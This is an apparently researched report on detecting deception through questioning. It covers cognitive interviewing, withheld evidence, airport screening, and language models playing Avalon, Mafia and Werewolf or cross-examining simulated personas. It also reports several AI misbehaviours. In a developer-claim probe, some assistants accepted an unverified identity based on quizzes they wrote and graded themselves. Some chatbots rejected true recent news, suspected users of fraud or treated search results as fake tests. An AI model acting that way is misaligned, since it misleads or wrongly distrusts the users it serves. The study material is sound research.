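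| Last five questions | Interviewers: truths believed | Interviewers: lies caught | Interviewers: accuracy | Readers: truths believed | Readers: lies caught | Readers: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 75% | 20% | 48% | 60% | 43% | 52% |
| Planning | 60% | 40% | 50% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Space and time | 75% | 55% | 65% | 67% | 70% | 68% |

Questions about planning helped little, perhaps because liars had just spent five minutes planning a false story and could answer them easily. Questions about space and time helped more. The readers' d′ was about 0.1 for the general questions and 1.0 for the space and time questions.

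Parkhouse and Ormerod conclude that the technique helps people who read an interview afterwards but not the interviewer. The evidence against a benefit for interviewers is weak. The interviewers' 65% comes from only 40 interviews, so the true figure could be from about 50% to 78%, a range that includes the readers' 68%. The evidence for a benefit to readers is also limited. They judged only 20 different transcripts with questions about space and time, ten of them from liars, and a few unusually poor liars could account for much of the improvement.

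Liars and honest people both found the questions harder, by about the same amount, and liars said as much as truth-tellers did. In theory, the questions should be harder only for liars, so they did not work for the expected reason either. Even with the most useful questions, the readers disbelieved a third of the honest interviewees. If 5 in 100 users lied, an assistant that matched those readers would catch three or four of the liars and wrongly suspect 31 honest users.

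### The dispute over 71% and 56%

Asking unanticipated questions is one of three methods that make up the cognitive approach. The other two are making the interview more mentally demanding and encouraging people to say more. *A cognitive approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) pooled studies of all three. In the 14 studies that compared the cognitive approach directly with standard interviews, average accuracy was 71% with the cognitive approach and 56% with standard interviews.

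The overall accuracy of 71% is odd, because the same meta-analysis gives 67% for truths and 67% for lies, and the overall accuracy of a single set of verdicts can't be higher than both. Presumably some studies reported only overall accuracy, so the averages cover different studies.

Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach to lie detection*, objected that the 71% mixes two kinds of result. In some studies people judged who was lying, while in others researchers coded the transcripts for features such as detail and used a statistical formula to sort liars from truth-tellers. According to Parkhouse and Ormerod, the reanalysis found 62% accuracy for human judges and 78% for formulas. Levine and his colleagues also found that accuracy in the standard interviews was unusually low, which made the cognitive approach look better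 by comparison, and that the most favourable results came from the least reliable data.

Vrij, Blank and Fisher replied in 2018 that they had good statistical grounds for averaging the two kinds of result, and that the link between unreliable data and high accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). They added that both sides had concluded that the improvement is modest.

For an assistant, 62% is the better guide, because a formula needs many labelled interviews that follow the same script.

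A later meta-analysis, *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?* (Mac Giolla and Luke, 2020), covered only human judges. It found an average accuracy of 60%, which fell to 55% after a correction for bias, with a confidence interval (49% to 61%) that includes chance. Judges whom the researchers had told which cues to focus on were right 76% of the time, compared with 52% for judges who did not know what to look for.

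The 76% figure probably overstates what a company would gain by adding a sentence to its assistant's instructions about which cues to look for. Mac Giolla and Luke found signs of publication bias and large differences between studies, and they note that researchers have hardly examined liars' countermeasures. The informed judges also knew which cue the interview was meant to bring out, and a series of statements can teach judges what is normal for that cue. When Markowitz and Levine gave language models theories of deception, the models' tendency to call speakers honest or lying changed much more than their ability to tell lies from truths. But most of those speakers hadn't faced questions designed to strengthen the cues, so a model that both asks the questions and knows what to look for might do better.

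Accuracy can be still higher after training. Brennen and Magnussen describe a study in which experienced US police officers' accuracy rose from barely above chance to around 90% after eight hours of instruction in how to interpret the details of a statement. They recommend waiting for other laboratories to repeat the study, because a single laboratory produced much of the evidence for the method.

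### Asking for the account in another form

An interviewer can also ask for the same story again in a way that is hard to rehearse. After the traveller describes the theft, the interviewer might say, "Now start from the moment you noticed the case was gone and work backwards," or ask her to draw the platform. A third option is to give her a model statement, a very detailed account of something unrelated, to show how much detail the interviewer wants.

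In *Combining Verbal Veracity Assessment Techniques to Distinguish Truth Tellers from Lie Tellers*, Vrij, Mann and colleagues (2021) used all of these in one interview. They sent 94 people on a mission and told half of them to lie about parts of it. Everyone gave a free account, then heard a model statement and told the story again, then told it in reverse order, and then made a sketch. Truth-tellers reported more complications at every stage, and the gap was larger after the whole interview than after the free account.

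The benefit seems to come from getting people to say more, however they are asked. *Sketching while narrating as a tool to detect deceit* (Vrij, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 122 people in which truth-tellers gave more details than liars only when they drew while they talked. The drawings themselves did not differ between the two groups. An assistant could easily use a model statement by showing the user a sample answer, but this would also show a liar what a convincing answer looks like.

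### Whether liars contradict themselves

*Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* reports that earlier research on repeated interviews found liars to be as consistent as truth-tellers, although many people, including professionals, treat an inconsistent story as a sign of lying. Liars probably stay consistent by trying to repeat what they said before. For example, a lying traveller might memorise "ten past four, by the ticket machine" and say it each time, while an honest one goes back to her memory and may say "about four" on Monday and recall on Thursday that a train had just left.

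Such changes usually do not mean that a memory is wrong. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory for the truth* describes an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which people recalled an event twice.

| Type of detail | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Reported both times | 95% |
| Left out the second time | 93% |
| Added the second time | 87% |
| Contradicted between the two accounts | 49% |

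New details are usually true, so an assistant that treats them as suspicious will mostly be doubting true statements. Contradictions are better grounds for suspicion, but they are still weak evidence of lying. At most one of two conflicting versions can be right, so honest mistakes would produce an accuracy of about half. The honest accounts contained few contradictions.

Interviewers can make it harder for liars to give the same answers twice. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* reports an experiment in which interviewers asked focused questions, some about minor details, and told people to answer without delay. The interviewers also waited longer than usual before the second interview and did not announce it in advance. Under these conditions, liars were less consistent than truth-tellers and gave more evasive answers. In a follow-up, *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive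 Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, 475 students and 142 police officers judged transcripts after learning to look for these cues. Their accuracy ranged from 60% to over 90%, and evasive answers were the more useful cue.

A chat removes nearly all of those conditions. The liar can scroll up to read the earlier answer, copy it and take an hour to reply. An honest user who answers from memory is more likely than the liar to give answers that vary.

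### Holding back a known fact

In the methods described so far, the interviewer knows only what the interviewee says about the event. In strategic use of evidence, the interviewer also knows a fact from another source and withholds it until the interviewee has committed to a story.

Suppose the retailer's app has logged 40 hours of music played through the man's headphones. If the assistant tells him this first, he can say that the hinge was cracked from the start but he used them anyway. If it first asks him to describe what happened after he opened the box, he may write, "I saw the crack straight away, so I never even put them on." The assistant can then ask whether anyone else has used them, and wait to mention the log until he has said no, which rules out the easiest innocent explanation, that someone else was listening.

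The method relies on liars tending to avoid or deny anything that might incriminate them, while honest people are more forthcoming. In research described in *Verbal Lie Detection*, revealing the evidence in steps, from vague to precise, worked best. An interviewer might first say that he has information about a recent visit to the station, and only later mention camera footage of the suspect at a particular locker and time. *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* explains that liars who begin to suspect that the interviewer has evidence often change their story to fit it, and so contradict what they said before.

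Brennen and Magnussen consider this the most promising method that people can use. They cite two meta-analyses with effect sizes of 1.06 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.43) and 1.72 (1.18 to 2.25), both much larger than the 0.49 for verifiable details. The larger figure comes from *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (Oleszkiewicz and Watson, 2020), which covers only 16 studies. These effect sizes measure contradictions between statements and evidence, not how often an interviewer would correctly identify a liar.

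Some of the experiments also involve only guilty people. In *Interviewing Suspects in Denial*, 88 volunteers played criminals, and they contradicted the evidence more often when the interviewer held it back than when he revealed it early. That shows how to get liars to contradict the evidence, but not how often honest people would. Brennen and Magnussen note that innocent people do it too. For example, the man's daughter may have borrowed the headphones without telling him. Brennen and Magnussen recommend treating a contradiction as a reason to investigate further.

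Most assistants have no evidence of this kind, though one with memory might. It could ask the shop worker where she works before mentioning her old question about folding jumpers. Holding a fact back also works only once, because a user who learns which fact was held back can open a new chat and tell a story that fits it.

### Questioning passengers at airports

The strongest evidence that questioning exposes liars comes from a field trial. *Finding a needle in a haystack* (Ormerod and Dando, 2015) reports that airport security agents who tested passengers' stories caught 66% of those who were lying, while agents who looked for suspicious behaviour caught fewer than 5%.

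A press release from the University of Wolverhampton (2014), *New airport security screening method more than 20 times as successful at detecting deception*, describes the study's design. The researchers paid 204 people, including acting students and undercover detectives, £60 each to pose as passengers, and another £60 if they got through. Each had a week to prepare a false identity, such as a telecommunications engineer travelling from England to Chicago for an amateur fencing competition. Seventy-nine agents had two weeks of training in the new method, while 83 continued screening as usual.

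Ormerod and Dando described the method in a May 2015 presentation. The agent starts with friendly conversation to see how the passenger normally behaves, asks open questions that commit the passenger to a version of events, and then tests that version. After three rounds, the agent decides whether to let the passenger through. An agent might ask the fencer which weapon he uses and, if he says the épée, which parts of the body count as a target. Anyone who competes in épée knows that the whole body does. Bower's *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers* gives another example, in which the agent asks someone who claims to have studied at Oxford how to get from the railway station to the university by public transport.

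Bower also reports that the agents flagged a fraction of 1% of genuine passengers. The researchers do not know how many of the genuine passengers were lying about something. If nearly all of them were honest, the trained agents would have been right at least 82% of the time on equal numbers of liars and truth-tellers, far above the human benchmark. But there was only one impostor for every 1,000 genuine passengers. If the agents flagged 0.5% of genuine passengers, then among 100,000 genuine passengers and 100 impostors they would stop 500 and 66 respectively, so about one in nine of the people they stopped would be an impostor.

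There are other reasons for caution. The two groups of agents also differed in training, so some of the gain may have come from two weeks of practice and attention. The impostors risked losing £60 rather than their freedom, as the psychologist Mark Frank pointed out to Bower. Ormerod and Dando also market the method through a company. Still, a gap between 66% and 5% is too large to dismiss, and the impostors were probably not easy to spot, since agents who looked for suspicious behaviour caught so few of them.

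Ormerod also helped run the campus experiment, in which interviewers did little better than chance. The most likely reason the airport agents did better is that they based each question on what the passenger had just said, while the campus interviewers read out a fixed list. The airport liars also had to invent a whole life rather than a short errand. An assistant can tailor its questions as the agents did, but many of its users tell smaller lies than the airport liars did.

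Good questions also need not burden honest people. Dando and Ormerod (2020), in *Aviation security by consent using the Controlled Cognitive Engagement (CCE) alternative screening programme*, compared recordings of 120 genuine passengers, half screened with CCE and half with the older method. Agents using CCE asked about 10 questions instead of 27, but passengers said 203 words instead of 26 and revealed 18 pieces of information instead of 1. Interviews took about three minutes with both methods. Passengers enjoyed CCE more and were about as happy to share personal information, although one objected to questions about his or her history.

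### What a typed conversation changes

In all of these experiments the interviewers were people, and most of the liars had to answer aloud and at once. A chatbot's users can stop to think, keep notes, search the web or paste the question into another AI system, so cues that depend on mental effort are likely to be weaker. The impostors at the airport said less as the questions got harder, but a language model can write a liar an answer that is long enough and includes a few plausible complications.

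The effort of lying may show in how people use a computer, even if it doesn't show in the text. Parkhouse and Ormerod mention experiments in which people entering false information on a computer moved the mouse along longer paths when they answered unexpected questions. An assistant usually receives only the finished message. The company that runs it could record typing and mouse movements, but it would learn little from a pasted answer.

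Questions that test knowledge also work less well in a chat, where a liar can look up the answer in seconds. The fencing question works in a queue because the impostor cannot do that. The shop worker could have another assistant answer any general question about nursing, probably better than many nurses would. Questions about a particular place, such as how her supposed ward stores its sedatives, are harder to look up, but the assistant questioning her does not know the answer either and would have to judge whether her reply sounded right.

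Facts that the assistant or its operator can check are much less affected. Better wording does not help the headphones man if the app shows 40 hours of use, and fluency does not help the shop worker if the nursing register doesn't list her. A follow-up question can turn a vague claim into one that a record could contradict. "They arrived broken" is easier to check once he has said when he opened the box, whether he used the headphones and whether anyone else did.

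In their 2015 presentation, Ormerod and Dando doubted that machines could do the agents' job, partly because liars mix lies with truth and someone has to challenge them in conversation. Language models can now hold that conversation, but liars can also use them to prepare their answers.

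## Language models as questioners and as players of deception games

In *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026) tested whether 16 language models notice when a user's latest request conflicts with an earlier one and the user doesn't mention a change of mind. For example, someone planning a trip for his wife and children later asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show.

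When the models only replied to the user, they detected 20% of the conflicts on average, and the best two detected 32%. Wang and colleagues also asked the models to classify the user's latest message as compatible with the earlier ones, an open change of mind, or an unannounced conflict. The average rose to 25% and the best score to 53%. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 28% to 40%, but GPT-5.5 fell from 30% to 12%. The models often treated conflicting messages as ordinary continuations of the conversation.

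These conflicts were between requests, not between lies and facts, and a blunt contradiction would probably be easier to spot. But a false story can contradict itself just as indirectly. If the headphones man says he never put the headphones on and later complains about weak bass, the assistant has to infer that he must have worn them. Training may help. After Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 2,487 constructed examples, it did better on their test than Claude Opus 4.8.

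### Finding the hidden players in Avalon

Games in which some players have to lie are another way to test how models use evidence from several turns. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of one such game, Avalon, in which three of the five players are Good and two are Evil, and only the Evil players know who is who. In each round, one player proposes a team of two or three for a "quest", everyone votes on the team, and its members secretly play a pass or a fail card. Only Evil players may play a fail card, and a single one makes the quest fail. Everyone sees who was on the team, how each player voted and whether the quest failed, but not who played which card. The players then discuss what happened. The first side to win three quests wins the game.

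Saad and colleagues gave each model the position of one Good player and asked it to name both Evil players among the other four. There are six possible pairs, so a random guess is right 16.7% of the time. The table shows results on 25 games that the researchers kept out of their training data.

| Model | Games in which it named both Evil players | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 25 | 72% |
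| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 of 25 | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 of 25 | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 of 25 | 48% |

With so few games, the ranking is uncertain. Claude's true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 86%.

The players' moves alone also gave the models a lot of information, so they did not have to rely on what the players said. In one game, the detector's own player and player 4 went on a two-person quest that failed. The detector had access to its own player's move, which was a pass, so player 4 had to be Evil. The next quest, with players 2, 3 and 5, also failed, so the other Evil player was one of those three. A guess among them would then be right one time in three, even without the dialogue.

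Across all 250 games that Saad and colleagues built, a random guess among the pairs that the quest results allow would be right about 32% of the time. If the 25 test games are typical, DeepSeek's 48% is not clearly better than that, though the other three scores are. The 32% baseline may also be too low, because it ignores the votes and treats every allowed pair as equally likely, even though a player who has been on three failed quests is more suspicious than one who has been on only one.

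The dialogue probably did help. In 44 of the 250 games, the quest results ruled out no pair, yet the study's reference analyses, which GPT-5.4 wrote without seeing the roles, named the right pair in 39 of those games. (A judge model that knew the roles usually chose between two versions of each analysis, which may have raised this figure.) But language models also wrote nearly all of the dialogue, mostly GPT-5.2, which knew every player's role. Each player had an assigned tactic and skill level. The most skilled Good players started with cooperative tactics, such as sharing evidence, and the most skilled Evil players started with manipulative ones, such as cherry-picking facts. The least skilled Evil players were instructed to make obvious slips, such as contradicting themselves. Liars and honest players were therefore designed to speak differently, whereas a lying user tries to sound honest.

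Saad and colleagues also used 20 games between people, with six players and several special roles. The detector has to pick two of five players, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. The researchers tested only versions of Qwen3-8B, a small model, on these games. Without extra training, it named exactly the right pair in 8 games (40%) with one prompt and 4 (20%) with another. The trained versions averaged between 20% and 47%, depending on the method. The version that did best on the machine-written games matched Claude Opus 5.5 there, with 18 of 25, but solved only 7 of the 20 human games. Training did make the model better at naming suspects round by round, raising its F1 from about 0.45 to between 0.53 and 0.60. The larger models' scores on machine-written games are a poor guide to how they would do against people.

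An older experiment shows that a general-purpose model can find some human liars without training for the task. In Mafia, a few players secretly agree on someone to kill each night, and by day everyone discusses and votes on whom to eliminate. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) gave GPT-4-Turbo transcripts of 28 games between people, cut off after different days and with the eliminated players' roles removed. The model named both mafia members 12.6% of the time, against 2.6% for guessing, and at least one of them 58.6% of the time, against 40.3%. It did better with longer transcripts, finding at least one mafia member in 46% of those that ended after the first day and 74% of those that ended after the third.

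The same detector did slightly worse on games between copies of GPT-4o, which chose their own words to try to win. It found at least one mafia member in 52% of those transcripts. The difference is small and could be due to chance, but it suggests that machine-written lies are not always easier to spot. Detection in the Avalon games may have depended more on the assigned tactics than on the dialogue being machine-written.

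### Judging one statement at a time

Models do much worse at judging single statements than at judging a player, when they can draw on everything the player has said and done. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had language models play 100 games of Werewolf, a close relative of Mafia, with two werewolves among eight players. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players rated how suspicious it seemed. The ratings had an AUC of 0.55 to 0.58, depending on the role, about the same as the human benchmark of 0.57. The werewolves won 70 of the 100 games.

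Speakers in this study marked 69% of their statements as deceptive. Even ordinary villagers, who have no secret role to protect, marked most of theirs, often because they had hedged or left something out. A player who failed to spot this kind of deception did not necessarily miss a lie in the usual sense. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often the werewolves deceived, so its AUC is more useful than its overall accuracy of 52%.

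Suspicion of the werewolves rose from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% by the end, while suspicion of the villagers stayed near 45%. Signal detection theory explains why weak evidence can add up. If a detector averages its suspicion over n independent statements from the same person, then

d′ over n statements = √n × d′ for one statement

An AUC of 0.57 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.25. Combining 16 independent statements would raise d′ to 1.0 and the AUC to about 0.76. The real gain is smaller because one person's statements are not independent. An honest person who naturally sounds evasive will sound evasive in all 16, so more statements will only increase the detector's confidence in the wrong answer. An assistant can benefit in the same way from asking follow-up questions, but only to the extent that each answer adds new information.

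### Why games favour the detector

In Avalon, lies can conflict with a public record. An Evil player who makes a quest fail has to explain the failure to players who know who was on the team. When the shop worker falsely claims to be a nurse, the conversation contains no such record to check the claim against.

A detector in Avalon also knows that exactly two players are liars, so it only has to name the two most suspicious. As with paired statements from one speaker, it needs no threshold, and truth bias cannot distort the result. An assistant talking to a customer, by contrast, doesn't know whether anyone is lying.

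The bell-curve model gives a rough idea of how much the proportion of liars matters. A detector needs a d′ of about 1.8 to name the right two of four players 72% of the time. Suppose a retailer's assistant could separate lying customers from honest ones equally well, which is optimistic, and 5% of customers lied. With a threshold halfway between the two groups' average scores, it would classify about 82% of each group correctly. Among 1,000 customers, it would catch about 41 of the 50 liars but also suspect about 175 of the 950 honest customers, so roughly four in five of its accusations would be false. In Avalon, half of the candidates are Evil, so most of the players the same detector accused would be Evil.

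### How real people fare under cross-examination

In *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026), a model does the questioning. The paper takes its method from a 1954 CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. The police asked follow-up questions that built on earlier answers, confronted people with outside facts and had them describe the same events repeatedly.

In the automated version, GPT-5 starts with ten basic questions, such as the person's year of birth and number of children. It then asks 40 more, each based on the answers so far. GPT-5.1 picks out claims that a web search can check, and at the end GPT-5 repeats the ten basic questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash looks for contradictions in the whole interview, including some that appear only when three or more answers are compared. One respondent named a spouse, later said the spouse had died in 2004, and then gave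 a wedding date in 2018.

That respondent was a language model playing a person. Researchers and companies increasingly use such simulated people, for instance to train doctors or test products. Kim and colleagues tested whether simulated people stay consistent, using eight groups of ten, each built with a different method or service. For comparison, they paid 63 real people $30 each to take the same interview in a chat window. The table covers the real people and four of the simulated groups.

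| Group | Answers that contradicted nothing earlier | Questions properly answered | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 94% | 86% | 94% |
| Nemotron Personas | 97% | 71% | 93% |
| DeepPersona | 98% | 62% | 89% |
| Twin 2K 500 | 98% | 38% | 95% |
| Character.ai | 75% | 81% | 46% |

The real people had the best score for internal consistency, 0.90 out of 1, mainly because they answered more of the questions. The score combines the first two columns. They contradicted themselves in about 6% of their answers, or roughly three times per interview, and five of the eight simulated groups did so less often. An assistant that treated every contradiction as a lie would therefore suspect many honest people, often sooner than it suspected an invented person.

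Some of the apparent contradictions may have been the program's mistakes. When people responded to a repeated question with "I already answered that", the evaluating model counted the reply as inconsistent. For 18% of the claims the program tried to check, people did not confirm that the search had found what they meant. About 95% of the claims the program could check held up, but people's external consistency score was only 0.66 because only about half of their answers contained anything a web search could verify.

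Kim and colleagues told everyone to answer sincerely, so the study measures how often honest people seem inconsistent but not how often liars do. It does suggest that a false identity can survive questioning through evasion, since several of the simulated groups avoided contradictions partly by giving vague or irrelevant answers. This fits the finding from repeated interviews that evasive answers are a more useful cue than inconsistent ones. But the simulated people in the Nemotron group answered 71% of the questions and still contradicted themselves only half as often as real people. A liar who had a language model write the answers might look equally consistent.

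### Identity tests that a model writes and grades

Testing a user's knowledge instead of their consistency creates a different problem. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five assistants, without evidence, that the user had helped develop them. All five rejected the claim, and the researchers then asked each one to write questions to check it.

| Assistant | Bare claim | Response to the request for a test | Final answer |
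|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Rejected | Declined to test | Could not verify |
| ChatGPT | Rejected | Asked questions | Could not verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Rejected | Asked questions | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Rejected | Asked questions | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Rejected | Asked questions | Verified |

Claude declined because it couldn't check the answers. ChatGPT asked questions but explained that good answers would show only knowledge, not identity. The other three had at first correctly refused to believe that the user was a developer, but then accepted the claim because of a test they had made up themselves, without seeing a login, an employee record or any other credential. Abbas and Xu report one outcome per assistant, so the results don't show how often each would make this mistake. Llama 3.2 is also an old model.

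The "verified" verdicts did not give the user any new permissions. Replies from Qwen and Mistral stated that the user's access had not changed, and Llama still refused to reveal passwords and similar secrets. The danger is that other software might rely on the verdict. For example, if an assistant saved "this user is a developer" in its memory, it could treat that as fact in a later conversation.

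These tests fail because the same model writes the questions, decides what counts as a good answer and grades the answers, with no independent record to check them against. Harder questions do not solve this because, as Abbas and Xu point out, nothing shows that the person who types an answer came up with it.

In the 1950s television game show *To Tell the Truth*, three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and four judges questioned them to find the real one. Hazra and Majumder's *To Tell The Truth* (2023) analysed 150 of these games. The judges picked the right person 41.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. GPT-4, working from transcripts, was right 34.7% of the time. With a more structured method, in which it compared each answer with the known facts and looked for signs such as ambiguity and overconfidence, its results were close to the judges'. The game was hard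 partly because the real person had to answer truthfully but shared in the prize money when judges guessed wrong, and so had little reason to stand out.

A model that quizzes the shop worker about sedatives is in a similar position, except that it has no guarantee that a real nurse is taking part. Even if she answers every question correctly, only external verification can show whether she is a nurse.

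## Implausible claims and the limits of what a model knows

An assistant with no record to check a claim against can still judge how likely the claim is. If the shop worker said she was nineteen and in charge of a hospital's nurses, most people would doubt her without checking a register. That doubt depends on knowing what is normal, and a language model's knowledge has gaps and a cut-off date.

### Plausibility in people's accounts

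Liars tend to tell less plausible stories. In the 2003 survey of cues by DePaulo and her colleagues, plausibility had an effect size of only 0.23, but this was the eighth largest among the 50 cues that researchers had tested more than five times. *Plausibility* (Vrij, Deeb and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed five experiments with 885 people in total and found much larger effects. Truth-tellers described something real, such as a trip or a theft, and liars made up something similar. Raters then scored how likely it was that events had happened as described, on a seven-point scale. The effect sizes ranged from 0.71 to 1.18, equivalent to 64% to 72% accuracy at the best threshold. Plausibility separated liars from truth-tellers better than any other cue in those experiments, including complications.

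Even so, Vrij and colleagues advise against using plausibility to judge honesty for now, because they can't tell an investigator how to rate it. Raters within each experiment agreed fairly well, but there were usually only two, and people with different backgrounds may disagree about what is normal. The number of details, complications and checkable sources in an account explained about 37% of the variation in the ratings. Some of the rest probably came from what the raters knew about the situation.

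One of the liars, for example, was a businessman flying from Tokyo to Barcelona who pretended to be going on a weekend break. He named the sights he would visit, described complications in planning the trip and could show a hotel reservation. But he was staying for less than 48 hours, and few people fly that far for so short a holiday.

Knowing about the situation can make lies much easier to detect. Vrij and colleagues cite experiments by Blair and others in which some judges received background information, for instance that a test was very hard, before deciding whether a high scorer had cheated. Those judges were right 75% of the time, compared with 57% for judges without the information. A language model's training text covers far more situations than any human judge has read about, so a model might seem well suited to this kind of detection.

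### When an unlikely claim suggests a lie

The rarity of an event is not enough to show that someone who reports it is lying. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the right comparison:

odds of a lie = (liars ÷ honest users) × (share of liars who make the claim ÷ share of honest users who make it)

Suppose 1,000 people ask a medical assistant how to take a strong drug, and 100 of them lie about why they need it. Doctors prescribe the drug for a common kind of pain and for a rare disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Of the 900 honest users, 45 have the rare disease, a far larger share than in the general population, because people with the disease have a reason to ask. Most liars have never heard of it, so only 2 mention it. Then someone in a popular video advises people who want the drug to name the disease, and 60 of the next 100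 liars do.

| | Before the video | After the video |
|---|---|---|
| Honest users who claim the disease | 45 of 900 (5%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| Liars who claim the disease | 2 of 100 (2%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Liars' share ÷ honest users' share | 0.4 | 12 |
| Chance that the claim is a lie | 4% | 57% |

Before the video, users who claim to have the rare disease are less likely to be lying than users overall, 10% of whom lie. After the video, the same claim is more likely to be a lie than not. The disease affects 1 person in 10,000 in both cases, but that figure is not part of the calculation, so it gives a model no reason to doubt the claim.

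The same reasoning applies to the headphones man. The retailer needs to know what share of the customers who report a cracked hinge broke it themselves. If only 1 pair in 500 arrives with a cracked hinge, that doesn't make his story unlikely, because the other 499 pairs go to customers most of whom never report one. The businessman's story does deserve suspicion, because hardly any honest tourist would tell it, while someone hiding the purpose of a two-day trip has to give some other reason for it.

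A model rarely has information about either share. It may have a rough estimate of how common a disease is, but not of how many people with the disease use a particular assistant, or how many liars have seen the video. Vrij and colleagues leave open whether people find true accounts of rare events implausible. If models also rate such accounts as implausible, they will tend to flag honest people with unusual lives as possible liars.

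### Events after the training data end

People use a language model after its training data end, so honest users regularly mention things the data don't cover. If a user says a war broke out last week, the data would contain nothing about it whether or not it had happened, so the lack of any record isn't evidence either way. A missing record counts against a claim only if the data should have covered the event, as with a war that supposedly began ten years ago.

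Models have not always reasoned this way. In November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince it that the year was 2025. The model's training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that it wrongly accused Karpathy of trickery and kept rejecting his evidence. Once it could go online, it accepted the date and apologised.

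In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and Perplexity also rejected the question's premise. Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly, according to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

Outdated training data can't be the whole explanation. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that when researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT two days after the raid, it searched the web and answered correctly. Its developer was unlikely to have retrained it in between. The researchers concluded that the problem was how the system decided when to search. Perplexity's spokesperson instead told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and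 devoted less computing power to it. If so, treating the user as suspect helped produce the wrong answer, because the system put less effort into a question that especially needed checking.

The problem has continued since then, at least in some products. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool reports that Gemini invented links to support statements about a recent war, then explained that it had treated 2026 as being in the future. The Gemini website gave the same user working links. These are single reports, and nobody has measured how often assistants tell users that true events are false.

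### Why telling a model the date may not be enough

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that stating the date in the assistant's instructions, the obvious remedy, changes less than one might expect. The researchers gave models the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and checked whether the most likely next word was in the past tense ("was") or in the present or future ("is" or "will"). They took the first year at which present and future forms became more likely than past ones as the year implied by the model's grammar. Across 13 models without further training as assistants, that year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data.

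The researchers then stated a different year in the instructions. When models had to name the current year, they gave the stated one 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by their verb tenses matched it only 1.7% of the time. A model can name the current year correctly and still use verb tenses that fit an earlier one. The tested models were fairly small, and using the wrong tense is not the same as disbelieving a user, but the result may help explain some odd behaviour in larger models.

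The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* gives examples from February 2026. When asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and answered correctly, but its written reasoning included the remark that the 2026 dates and the mention of JD Vance as vice-president suggested satire or an alternate reality. For another question, it concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that someone was testing it. The post reports that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end. Still, a model that suspects its search results are fake may dismiss evidence that an honest user is telling the truth.

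### What search changed

Chatbots answer questions about recent news much more accurately when they can search the web. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC News stories over two weeks in February 2026. On US and Canadian news, the chatbots were right 89% to 97% of the time with search and 51% to 61% without it. Guessing would score 20%. When the researchers removed the answer options in a smaller test, accuracy fell by about 16 points.

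Only 8.2% of the errors in the main test came from a model overriding what it had found with its own reasoning or beliefs, although the share for Gemini 3 Pro was 21.2%. In more than 70% of cases, the system had found nothing useful or had found a source with different details. The problem was worst in Hindi, where accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other regions. For example, the BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but English-language sources put the figure at 10% to 12%. An assistant could easily contradict a Hindi speaker who quoted the BBC accurately.

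Search also exposes an assistant to false information. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. In 2024, most chatbots declined many questions about news and politics. A year later, they could search the web and answered every question, but the share of Gemini's responses containing false information rose from 7% to 17%. Claude's share did not change. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) reports that in February 2026, both chatbots repeated invented facts from a blog post that a BBC journalist had written as a test. A system that trusts whatever it finds will doubt fewer true statements but accept more false ones.

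Both kinds of error appear in a trial that the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began in February 2026. Full Fact asked several models about circulating claims and found 39 major errors in the first five months. The most common error was accepting fake or mislabelled images as genuine. But Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated, even after Full Fact had published an article about it, and Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was the mayor of New York. OpenAI and Google objected that the trial had used versions for software developers rather than the products most people use. Google added that its website consistently debunked the same claims.

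### Where checking works

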